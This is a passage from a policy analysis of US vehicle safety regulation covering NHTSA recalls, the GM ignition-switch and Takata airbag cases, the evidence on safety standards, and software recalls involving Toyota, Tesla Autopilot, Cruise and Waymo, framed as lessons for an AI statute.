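### Why manufacturers rarely fight

Few disputes now get as far as the wheels case did. Companies usually agree to a recall near the end of an investigation, before NHTSA makes a formal decision. Mashaw and Harfst quote Allan Kam, a former NHTSA enforcement lawyer, who said in 2001 that in a standoff "the manufacturer blinks first". *Wheels* and *Pitman Arms* left companies with weak legal arguments, and even a company with a good argument can lose more by fighting than it saves. GM won the X-car case, but the publicity hurt the cars' sales. A company that resists may also have to explain itself to Congress and to injured customers' lawyers, who can use the documents that a recall reveals.

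This pressure affects even companies that NHTSA has not contacted, because they cannot know when the agency will find the problem or an employee will report it. A manufacturer that starts a recall itself avoids the accusation that it hid a danger. Mashaw and Harfst therefore doubt the value of separating influenced recalls, which follow an NHTSA investigation, from voluntary ones.

NHTSA sometimes backs down too. WardsAuto's *Pena Throws in Towel on GM Truck Recall* describes how the Department of Transportation pursued GM over the risk that its 1973 to 1987 full-size pickups would catch fire in side collisions. GM prepared to fight the case and reportedly lined up half a dozen former heads of NHTSA to speak for it. The Justice Department advised that the government could not win, and Transportation Secretary Federico Peña dropped the case. Negotiation tends to produce quicker recalls than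 litigation, but the result depends on what each side expects a court to decide.

### How many vehicles get repaired

The 997 recalls of 2025 covered 31.3 million vehicles and items of equipment. NHTSA influenced 123 of these recalls (12%), which accounted for 15.8 million vehicles and items, half the total. In 2024, the recalls it influenced accounted for 27% of vehicles and items. One or two very large recalls can change this share a lot, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of how active the agency has been.

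A recall does not guarantee a repair. The average completion rate for vehicle recalls that began in 2024 was 73.4%. Since 2014, the yearly average has ranged from 61.5% to 73.4% without rising steadily. The 2024 figure may be slightly too high because NHTSA includes a recall only after five quarters of reports or once every vehicle has been repaired. The average therefore includes recalls from late 2024 that quickly reached 100% but may not yet include slower ones.

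Delays in producing the remedy are part of the problem. From 2021 to 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy available within two months for 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Large recalls often need millions of parts that do not yet exist, and owners who receive a warning before they can schedule a repair may not respond to the next letter.

NHTSA has found that a car's age also has a statistically significant effect on recall completion. Manufacturers find owners through state registration records, which become less reliable as a car changes hands. Once the warranty expires, owners are also less likely to take the car to a franchised dealer, where staff could spot an outstanding recall and do the repair. Some owners will not give up a day's use of an old car for a repair they do not think urgent, even if it is free. Some cars recorded as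 unrepaired may already have been scrapped.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) likewise identified owners' awareness as one of the main influences on repair rates. GAO recommended that NHTSA study these influences regularly and keep better records of what had worked in past campaigns. NHTSA agreed, but by January 2026 it had completed neither task. Recalls do not expire, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, so completion rates can keep rising for years. Rates are lower for products without a registration system. Child seats, tyres and separately sold equipment all averaged below 60% for 2024 recalls.

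### The GM ignition switch

Every step after the five-day deadline depends on the manufacturer deciding that it has a safety defect. GM took more than a decade to decide this about its ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, especially if the key ring was heavy or the car hit a bump. The engine then lost power, and in some crashes the airbags did not inflate.

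GM has said it knew of a problem with certain switches as early as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. GM told NHTSA of a safety defect on 7 February 2014, in a report covering 619,122 cars. Two more reports over the next seven weeks raised the total to 2,190,934. The last report added nearly 824,000 vehicles because repairers had installed about 90,000 faulty switches as spare parts and GM could not tell which cars had them.

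An internal inquiry that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas concluded that engineers had treated the loss of power as an inconvenience to customers and had failed to connect it with the airbags. A supplier also improved the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, which made it much harder for investigators to see why older cars behaved differently from newer ones.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted reporting the defect late and agreed to address several causes of the delay. It had to cut the number of steps before a recall decision, share information better between departments and train employees not to play down safety problems in writing. It also agreed never to postpone a recall decision because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. *Wheels* had already established that the government can prove a defect without knowing its cause, but GM's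 engineers had kept looking for the cause while the cars stayed on the road.

GM paid a $35 million fine, then the maximum for a related series of violations. That came to about $16 for each recalled vehicle, which would have been a weak deterrent if GM had faced no other costs. NHTSA had also missed warning signs. In 2007 it considered opening an investigation into the airbag failures but decided against it. In a 2015 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised NHTSA's handling of the case and made 17 recommendations for improving its defect investigations.

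### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators to many of the world's car manufacturers. Many of these inflators used ammonium nitrate to produce the gas that fills the bag. Years of heat and humidity can degrade this chemical, making it burn too fast. The inflator can then burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. These inflators have killed more than 25 people in the United States, where manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of them.

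In a plea agreement dated 13 January 2017, Takata admitted that it had known since about 2000 that some of its inflators did not meet car manufacturers' specifications and that some had burst in testing (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2018). It had sent the manufacturers false test data to keep their business. NHTSA's early warning system could not correct for the false data, because manufacturers could report only what they knew.

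A Takata airbag inflator burst in a Honda in 2004, and the two companies treated it as an isolated event. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. NHTSA asked a year later whether that was enough, but it closed its inquiry in 2010 after Takata attributed the failures to specific manufacturing mistakes. More recalls followed, each limited to the cars that the latest explanation seemed to cover. NHTSA did not open a broad investigation until June 2014. In May 2015 Takata declared defects in inflators fitted to about 34 million vehicles. The number of equipment items recalled for defects under NHTSA's influence rose from about 85,000 in 2014 to 33.9 million in 2015.

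NHTSA could call the inflators defective without knowing why they burst, but it depended on Takata's account of the cause to identify which cars contained dangerous ones. The delay also made the repair harder. Manufacturers suddenly needed tens of millions of replacement inflators, and the most dangerous old ones were often in ageing cars in hot, humid states. The owners of those cars were among the hardest to reach.

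## Did the standards and recalls work, and why did the regulator come to rely on recalls?

The recalls of GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbag inflators came far too late, but two bad cases are weak evidence of how much either standards or recalls have improved safety overall. The evidence on standards is much better than that on recalls, although most of it comes from NHTSA itself.

### Counting deaths that did not happen

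According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* (December 2024), the standards prevented 49 million injuries and more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. NHTSA put the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion, in 2019 dollars.

Most of the $17.3 trillion is the value the agency places on longer and healthier lives. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) also gives a narrower total of $3.7 trillion, which counts only avoided economic losses such as medical care, lost work and damaged property. That is still about three and a half times the cost.

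Nobody can observe a death that a car's design prevented, so researchers have to infer the number. Kahane explains the method with an example in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an earlier study of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 drivers, all unbelted and in cars with 1960 technology, die in frontal collisions with other vehicles. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags would have cut those by 25.3%, to 381.

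The real calculation starts with the deaths in modern cars, 381 in this example, and works back to the 1,000 that would have happened without the three features. The percentages come from crash records for vehicles built just before and just after a model gained each feature.

Kahane's estimates compare the real world with one in which cars kept their 1960 technology and nobody wore a belt. Kahane estimated that vehicle technology saved 27,621 lives in 2012, of which belts saved 15,485. The annual total more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to about 11,300, when states began requiring people to wear belts. Most of the cars already had belts, so some of the credit belongs to state laws aimed at drivers, the approach that the reformers of 1966 had distrusted. However, those laws would have achieved little if cars had not come with belts.

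### What manufacturers would have done anyway

NHTSA's announcement credited its standards with saving all 860,000 lives. Simons and colleagues were more careful, and separated equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily from equipment they attributed to the rules. They counted a feature as voluntary in the share of new cars that had it just before NHTSA proposed a standard, and kept that share fixed afterward. If 30% of new cars had the feature before the proposal and all of them had it two years later, they counted 30% as voluntary and 70% as the result of the standard from that year on.

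| 1968 to 2019, billions of 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Attributed to standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 464 | 586 | 1,050 |
| Benefits | 6,423 | 10,888 | 17,311 |
| Net benefits | 5,959 | 10,302 | 16,261 |

By this method, the standards account for 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits. The cost estimates come largely from studies in which engineers took safety equipment apart and priced it, and they also include the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. The average 2019 car had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, and the study attributes $1,604 of that to the standards.

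The weak point is the assumption that the share would have stayed at 30% without the standard. A feature that is spreading quickly would probably have kept spreading without a rule. Mashaw and Harfst raised this objection to NHTSA's earlier estimates, which credited a standard with the technology in nearly every car built after it took effect. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 of the life-saving technologies in passenger cars before the relevant standard required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars by the time it took effect. Nine of those 14 belonged to the first set of standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing standards. The 2024 method partly addresses this objection by crediting manufacturers with their early installations, but not with any later growth.

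The 63% could also be too low, because a company may fit a feature early in expectation of a rule, and some early versions would have failed the eventual test. The figure results from an accounting convention, and the true share could be a good deal lower or somewhat higher. But even if nine-tenths of the benefits attributed to the standards would have happened anyway, the remaining $1.1 trillion would be nearly twice the full attributed cost.

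Mashaw and Harfst also argue that nearly three-quarters of the fall in the death rate would have happened without vehicle safety technology. Deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. NHTSA estimated that without the technology, the rate would still have fallen to 1.96 because of safer roads, less drunk driving, better trauma care and other changes.

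That conclusion depends on which cause is subtracted first. The other changes cut the rate by 57%, from 4.57 to 1.96, and the technology cut what remained by 58%, from 1.96 to 0.82. If the technology were subtracted first, it would get the larger share of the decline instead. The figures are consistent with the two having contributed about equally.

Standard 208, which covers belts and airbags, and six other standards from before 1974 accounted for about 90% of the saved lives that NHTSA credited to safety standards in 2012. Most of the dozens of standards had no measurable effect on deaths.

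### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

Kahane's example takes 1,000 crashes as given and counts how many drivers would survive them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that regulation changes the number of crashes. A belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who may then drive a little faster or less carefully. Some of the additional crashes would injure pedestrians and others whom the belt does not protect.

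Peltzman used trends in deaths and economic conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without regulation. He compared this estimate with the actual rate and found no benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he stated most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He was more tentative about the explanation, and the abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

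Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that regulation had an important effect on deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

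Later research on belt laws reached similar conclusions. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA assumed. They found no significant support for the theory that belted drivers take more risks. FORRT's entry under the same title in a database of replications records that Anderson and colleagues confirmed the benefit in 2023, finding that laws that let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9% fall in occupants' deaths.

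Studies disagree on whether drivers offset the benefits of safety features by driving less carefully. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most earlier tests found some offsetting behaviour, but they used national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers responded. The effect should also vary between features, because drivers cannot respond to protection they are unaware of. They know when they are wearing a belt, but few know whether their steering column is designed to collapse in a crash.

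Peltzman has since called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he defends the theory but says the open question is how large the response is in each case. On the evidence since 1975, the response is too small to cancel the standards' benefit, but NHTSA's totals are probably somewhat too high.

### The comparison with other countries

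In 1966, US roads had 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles traveled. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths in 2024, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an estimate of 36,640 for 2025. The 2025 estimate equals 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fifth of the 1966 rate.

Other rich countries have improved faster. Mashaw and Harfst cite figures showing that road deaths in 19 of them fell by an average of 56% between 2000 and 2013. Spain had the largest fall, at 75%, and the United States had the smallest, at 31%. These countries also regulate vehicle design, often by approving models before sale, so the comparison does not show that American standards failed. The gap could equally reflect differences in speed limits, drinking, road design or seat belt use. But the long decline in American deaths is weak evidence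 for the American system in particular, since countries with different systems had steeper declines.

### What recalls achieved

NHTSA began evaluating its standards in 1975, but it has never weighed the costs and benefits of recalls. In 1976 its advisory council asked whether the recall programme was worth the money and found that nobody knew. Four decades later, Mashaw and Harfst concluded that very little had changed.

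There is reason to expect recalls to have only a small benefit. A 2008 survey for Congress attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, mainly failed or worn tyres and brakes. Some of those vehicles needed maintenance rather than a recall. The head of the manufacturers' trade association later told Congress that the figure for 2014 was under 1%, excluding crashes caused by poor maintenance.

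These percentages understate what recalls can do, because they cover only the causes of crashes. A Takata inflator can kill someone who would otherwise have survived a crash, but the survey would have recorded the driver as the cause of that crash. Still, defects of this kind would have to be very common before repairing them could save as many lives as seat belts do.

The most favourable estimate is that recalling a model reduces its accidents by an average of 10%. It comes from a 2011 study by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva, which Mashaw and Harfst describe. Kevin McDonald, who doubts that recalls benefit the public, objected that the study had not controlled for several other influences on accident rates. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 survey. If vehicle failures cause about 2.4% of crashes, a model would have to fail far more often than average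 for repairing one defect to prevent 10% of its crashes. Recalls might also prevent crashes without any repair, if owners drive more cautiously after receiving a recall letter.

A narrower study, reported by Insurance Journal, produced a more plausible result. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, looked at claims for fires that started without a crash. Before a recall, vehicles with a known fire defect had 23% more of these claims than other vehicles, and afterwards they had 12% more. The recalls seem to have removed about half of the additional risk, and owners who ignored the recall letter may explain some of the rest. But such fires are rare, at 26 claims a year for every 100,000 vehicles, so the recalls prevented roughly three of these claims a year for every 100,000 vehicles.

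NHTSA has put the average cost of a recall at $100 per vehicle. About 21 million vehicles were recalled each year from 2002 to 2015, so recalls would cost $2.1 billion a year if every owner responded. Mashaw and Harfst double the figure to more than $4 billion because research on share prices suggests that manufacturers' indirect costs are larger than their direct ones. The doubling is questionable, since a company's shares may fall because its customers switch to a competitor, which is no loss to the country as a whole. The White House budget office's estimates of the cost of all NHTSA's major rules from 2002 to 2012 had a midpoint of about $5.5 billion a year.

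Fear of a recall may also lead manufacturers to design and test their cars more carefully. None of these figures include that possible benefit, and nobody has measured how many defects it prevents. A leading consumer group has acknowledged that the vast majority of recalls involve no deaths or injuries. This could mean that many recalls are trivial, or that they happen early enough to prevent harm.

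### Why NHTSA moved towards recalls

NHTSA shifted from standards to recalls, although on this evidence standards were the better way to save lives. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. Over roughly the same period, new standards almost stopped. The agency later reported that the cost and weight of safety equipment in cars had changed little from 1974 to 1986, because no major new standard took effect. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the shift to how the courts, Congress and the White House treated standards and recalls.

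The courts were the first obstacle to NHTSA's standards. Manufacturers could challenge a standard before anyone had to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978, including the 1972 ruling on crash-test dummies and a 1978 case on antilock brakes. Judges wanted real-world evidence that the technology was practicable. NHTSA could not provide it for standards meant to force companies to develop something new, because hardly anyone would build the technology until a standard required it. According to a safety campaigner's testimony, one industry executive said companies fought even minor proposals so that the agency would never get to the important ones.

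The same courts required much less of NHTSA in defect cases. After *Wheels* and *Pitman Arms*, the agency could win by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the cause or proving that anyone had been injured. Mashaw and Harfst consider this normal in American law, because judges were used to helping customers who had bought a faulty product but were wary of officials who wrote general rules for a whole industry.

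Congress reinforced the difference in 1974, after drivers who hated the ignition interlock complained to it in large numbers. The interlock stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. NHTSA had not wanted it, but it became an option under Standard 208 after President Nixon met Ford executives, who favoured it. The 1972 ruling then suspended the alternatives and left the interlock in place, so manufacturers fitted it to 1974 models.

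Safety advocates estimated that seat belt interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. Congress still banned NHTSA from requiring them, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future rules, though courts later found the veto unconstitutional. The same law made manufacturers repair defects free of charge, so it strengthened recalls while weakening NHTSA's power to set standards.

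From the mid-1970s the White House also required increasingly detailed cost-benefit analysis for new standards, but never for recalls. Inside the agency, lawyers and policy analysts gained control of rulemaking from the engineers. The head of the rulemaking office, who had been enthusiastic about using standards to force new technology, ended up at a research facility in rural Ohio.

### The airbag delay and the quiet years

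The fight over requiring automatic restraints lasted longest. NHTSA had reissued its requirement by the time President Reagan took office in 1981 with a promise to relieve the car industry of regulation. The agency then rescinded it, saying it could not predict whether the public would accept and use the restraints. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the decision was arbitrary. An agency therefore has to justify repealing a standard as well as issuing one. But courts seldom order an agency to start work on a new standard, so NHTSA still faced little legal risk if it didn't start one.

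Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole brought the requirement back, but it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers lobbied for laws that would count towards the two-thirds, while safety groups wanted belt laws worded so that they would not count. Their efforts led many states to pass belt laws, and belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to 88.5% in 2015.

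Ford chose airbags to comply with the standard, and newspapers began to report on drivers who had walked away from serious crashes. Buyers started asking for airbags. Both assumptions behind the 1966 Act, that drivers would not change and that safety would not sell, were at least partly wrong. Mashaw and Harfst believe that airbags were ready for mass production many years before they were required, and that thousands of people died because of the delay. An earlier mandate would have done less good than this suggests, because the first airbags killed some children and small adults.

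Few significant standards appeared between 1987 and 2002, a period that Mashaw and Harfst call the "Ice Age". Rulemaking had already slowed in the 1970s, and Reagan's appointees prolonged the slowdown. They rarely rejected proposals outright but kept sending them back for more research. One engineer recalled a proposal for a child-resistant hook in the back seat that would cost a dollar per car, and said the head of the agency kept asking for one that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left. John Dingell, who chaired the responsible House committee and whose district included Ford's headquarters, blocked attempts to revive the programme.

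Rulemaking recovered after 2002, largely on orders from Congress, but the new standards mostly followed what manufacturers were already doing. Buyers could get a built-in rear-view camera on 5% of cars in 2005 and on 85% by 2014, when NHTSA finally issued a rule requiring cameras. The agency estimated the rule would cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million for each life saved, although it normally valued a life at $6.1 million.

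Congress also ordered NHTSA to consider requiring power windows to reverse when something blocks them. All windows that close at one touch already did this, so NHTSA proposed to require it for those windows and reported that the costs and benefits were both zero. It withdrew the proposal in 2011.

NHTSA has avoided binding rules for some newer risks. In 2013 it issued voluntary guidelines on screens and other devices that distract drivers. They recommend that no task take the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time. One reason NHTSA didn't set a standard was that, as it understood the 1972 dummy ruling, a standard still needed a repeatable test, and drivers differ too much from one another for such a test.

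### Was litigation really to blame?

Cary Coglianese, who studies performance-based regulation, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that this history does not fit the data. NHTSA had continued to issue many rules, and courts had decided challenges to only about 2% of them. Recalls had not increased after the agency lost cases over standards or after it won cases over defects. Coglianese did find that the average number of final rules fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in 1977–86.

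Mashaw and Harfst reply that the count leaves out what the rules contained and when the lawsuits happened. Manufacturers sued over ambitious standards and often won, so NHTSA began writing standards they had no reason to fight, and lawsuits became rare. From 1986 to 2015 the agency faced only seven challenges to its rules, none from a major manufacturer. Interviews by the political scientist Marissa Golden support this account. A decade after the defeats of the 1970s, career staff told her they still wanted to avoid another.

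The reply is convincing about the content of the rules, but the small number of lawsuits cannot settle the argument, because we would expect it under either side's explanation. The timing is better evidence. Rulemaking declined after 1976, before Reagan took office, so his administration cannot have started the decline. The court defeats, the public backlash against seat-belt interlocks, or the new demand for cost-benefit analysis could have started it. Some decline was also likely once the agency had spent its first decade writing an entire set of standards from scratch.

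The recall figures support Mashaw and Harfst. The average number of defective vehicles recalled per year rose by almost 132% between 1966–85 and 1986–2015, while the number of registered vehicles rose by 64%, though exceptionally high totals in 2014 and 2015 inflate the recall figure. Litigation was probably one of several pressures towards recalls, and no one has shown how much of the change it caused.

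### What a copied statute would inherit

The 1966 Act still gives NHTSA the power to require new safety technology, but the agency largely stopped using it. Copying the Act's text into an AI statute would therefore not ensure that the regulator set demanding standards. That depends on matters the Act left to judges and later governments, especially what evidence a regulator needs before it can require a safeguard that nobody has yet used at scale. If the AI statute doesn't specify this, courts may again ask for evidence from use that only the standard could produce. A limited trial or a gradual phase-in could supply some of that evidence.

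An AI law would also need to subject standards and recalls to similar scrutiny. When standards have to pass a cost-benefit test and recalls do not, a cautious agency has a reason to prefer recalls whether or not they save more lives. Deadlines can push an agency to issue standards, as they did for the first ones in 1967, but someone has to enforce them. NHTSA missed its 2011 deadline for rear-view cameras and issued the rule in 2014, a day before a court was due to hear a lawsuit about the delay.

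NHTSA's gradual shift towards recalls did less harm than it might have in another industry, because the agency had already issued the few standards that save most of the lives. Seat belts and collapsible steering columns kept protecting people as the agency came to rely on recalls. A new regulator that relied on recalls before writing its most important standards would not have similar protections in place.

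## What happened when the fault lay in software or in an automated driver?

A software fault, unlike a burst airbag inflator, may leave investigators nothing to examine after a crash. The manufacturer can also replace the software in every car within days. NHTSA has handled software faults mainly through its power over defects, even in self-driving cars, because no federal standard tests how well a computer drives.

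### Toyota's electronic throttle

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. Toyota recalled millions of cars for two mechanical faults. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and the pedal itself could stick. Many people suspected a third cause, the electronic throttle, in which sensors and software had replaced the cable between pedal and engine. NHTSA had little software expertise, so it asked NASA to investigate.

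In February 2011, NASA's engineers reported on their analysis of the source code for Toyota's throttle and their tests of cars whose owners had complained. They identified two theoretical ways for the electronics to open the throttle without recording a fault, one of them a software malfunction that the monitoring system would miss, but found no evidence that either had happened on the road. They also warned that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, so their failure to find a fault did not rule one out. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further than the engineers when he announced that Toyota's electronics were not to blame.

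A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the episode in 2012. It thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, because the evidence pointed mostly to trapped pedals and to drivers pressing the wrong one. But the committee was troubled that the agency could not answer the suspicions about electronics by itself. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts and supported putting a recorder in every new car to store data such as speed and braking just before a crash.

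In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash after a software expert testified about bugs that could disable the throttle's safeguards. The verdict does not contradict NASA's findings, because the jury had to decide whether a fault had more likely than not caused one crash, while NASA was looking for a cause that would explain complaints across millions of cars.

### The 2016 guidance

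In September 2016 NHTSA published enforcement guidance on automated safety technologies. It created no new duties but explained how the agency would apply the 1966 Act. NHTSA said that software and later updates to it count as motor vehicle equipment, so a dangerous fault in either can be a safety-related defect.

The guidance also applied the rule on foreseeable misuse from the *Wheels* case to drivers who stop paying attention. Some systems let a driver hand over control but require the driver to take it back at short notice. If the design does not account for a driver who is predictably distracted at that moment, NHTSA may treat it as defective, even if the manufacturer tells drivers in the manual to watch the road.

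NHTSA did not apply this reasoning aggressively at first. At the time, it was investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a driver using it died in a collision with a truck in Florida, and it closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. By 2022 it had opened a much larger investigation. IoT World Today's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Autopilot* (2022) quotes the agency as saying that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

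### Software updates as recall repairs

A software update can serve as the free repair in a recall. The manufacturer still has to report the defect and write to owners, even if their cars have already installed the update. This legal process puts the defect on public record and lets NHTSA check the remedy, which it could not easily do if companies changed their software quietly. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for a change that needs no visit to a dealer.

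NHTSA counts the vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied wholly or partly over the air:

| Year | Vehicles | Share of all recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 7% |
| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 8% |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23% |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15% |

The totals overstate how many cars were fixed without a visit to a repair shop, since some of these recalls also involved physical repairs. A few large recalls account for much of the variation. Tesla's share of the vehicles in these recalls fell from 96% in 2023 to 15% in 2025, when Ford had more than half.

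### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed. The driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. NHTSA opened its second investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using the system encountered stopped emergency vehicles and their crews at the roadside.

Manufacturers notify NHTSA of a defect in a Part 573 report. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. Tesla did not report a cause. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

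The agency set out its evidence in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They excluded 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing on the crash, or the evidence was unclear. Most of the others fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.
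- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver seemed to have switched off the steering without realising it, while the speed control stayed on.

The strongest evidence was that many drivers could have seen the hazard well before the crash. Of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 incidents where staff identified the driver's response, the driver had not braked or had braked less than a second before the crash. Yet these drivers had passed Tesla's own checks on whether they were paying attention.

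NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. A comparison of this kind had helped GM win the X-car case, but this one favoured the agency. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely.

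NHTSA could not calculate how often cars using Autopilot crashed. Tesla's cars mostly transmitted data only after crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. The evidence showed that many drivers had failed to react to visible hazards, but not whether Autopilot made crashes more frequent overall.

Tesla's update made visual warnings more prominent and made the steering feature simpler to turn on and off. The update also added checks when drivers used the feature away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature. The investigation had taken 28 months, but Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a completion rate of 90% by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The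 average for recalls that began in 2024 was 73.4%.

These rates measure how many cars received the update, but NHTSA doubted that the update worked. In April 2024 it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The agency also asked why Tesla had left other updates on related problems out of the recall. In one set of tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA found that the update did not change when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

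Even a good remedy would not make every driver attentive, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that this one failed. The test is more direct evidence, but it covers only one way of defeating the checks. To judge the whole remedy, NHTSA would need to compare drivers' behavior and crashes per mile before and after the update.

### Cruise's pedestrian crash

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

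In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said the collision detection system could make the car pull over when it should stay where it was. The evidence was mainly video and data from this one crash. Cruise estimated that, without a change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The updated software would keep the car stationary in such a situation.

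By then Cruise's cars were already off the road. California requires a permit for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It had not resumed driverless rides when GM stopped funding the business in December 2024, so the remedy was never really tested in passenger service.

### Waymo's recalls

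Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had more chances to show whether its remedies work. It reported five defects between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Reported | Vehicles | What the car could do | Remedy when Waymo reported the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop for a school bus, then drive on too soon | New software already in every car |
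| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and when cars drove; final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a freeway construction zone and drive through at speed | Limits on freeway driving; software update began four days later |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
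| November 2026 | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to an officer directing traffic | New software already in use |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus defect to an August 2025 update that changed how the company's software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Neither feature was obviously dangerous by itself, and the fault appeared only when they interacted.

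Waymo's field monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. A week later, NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

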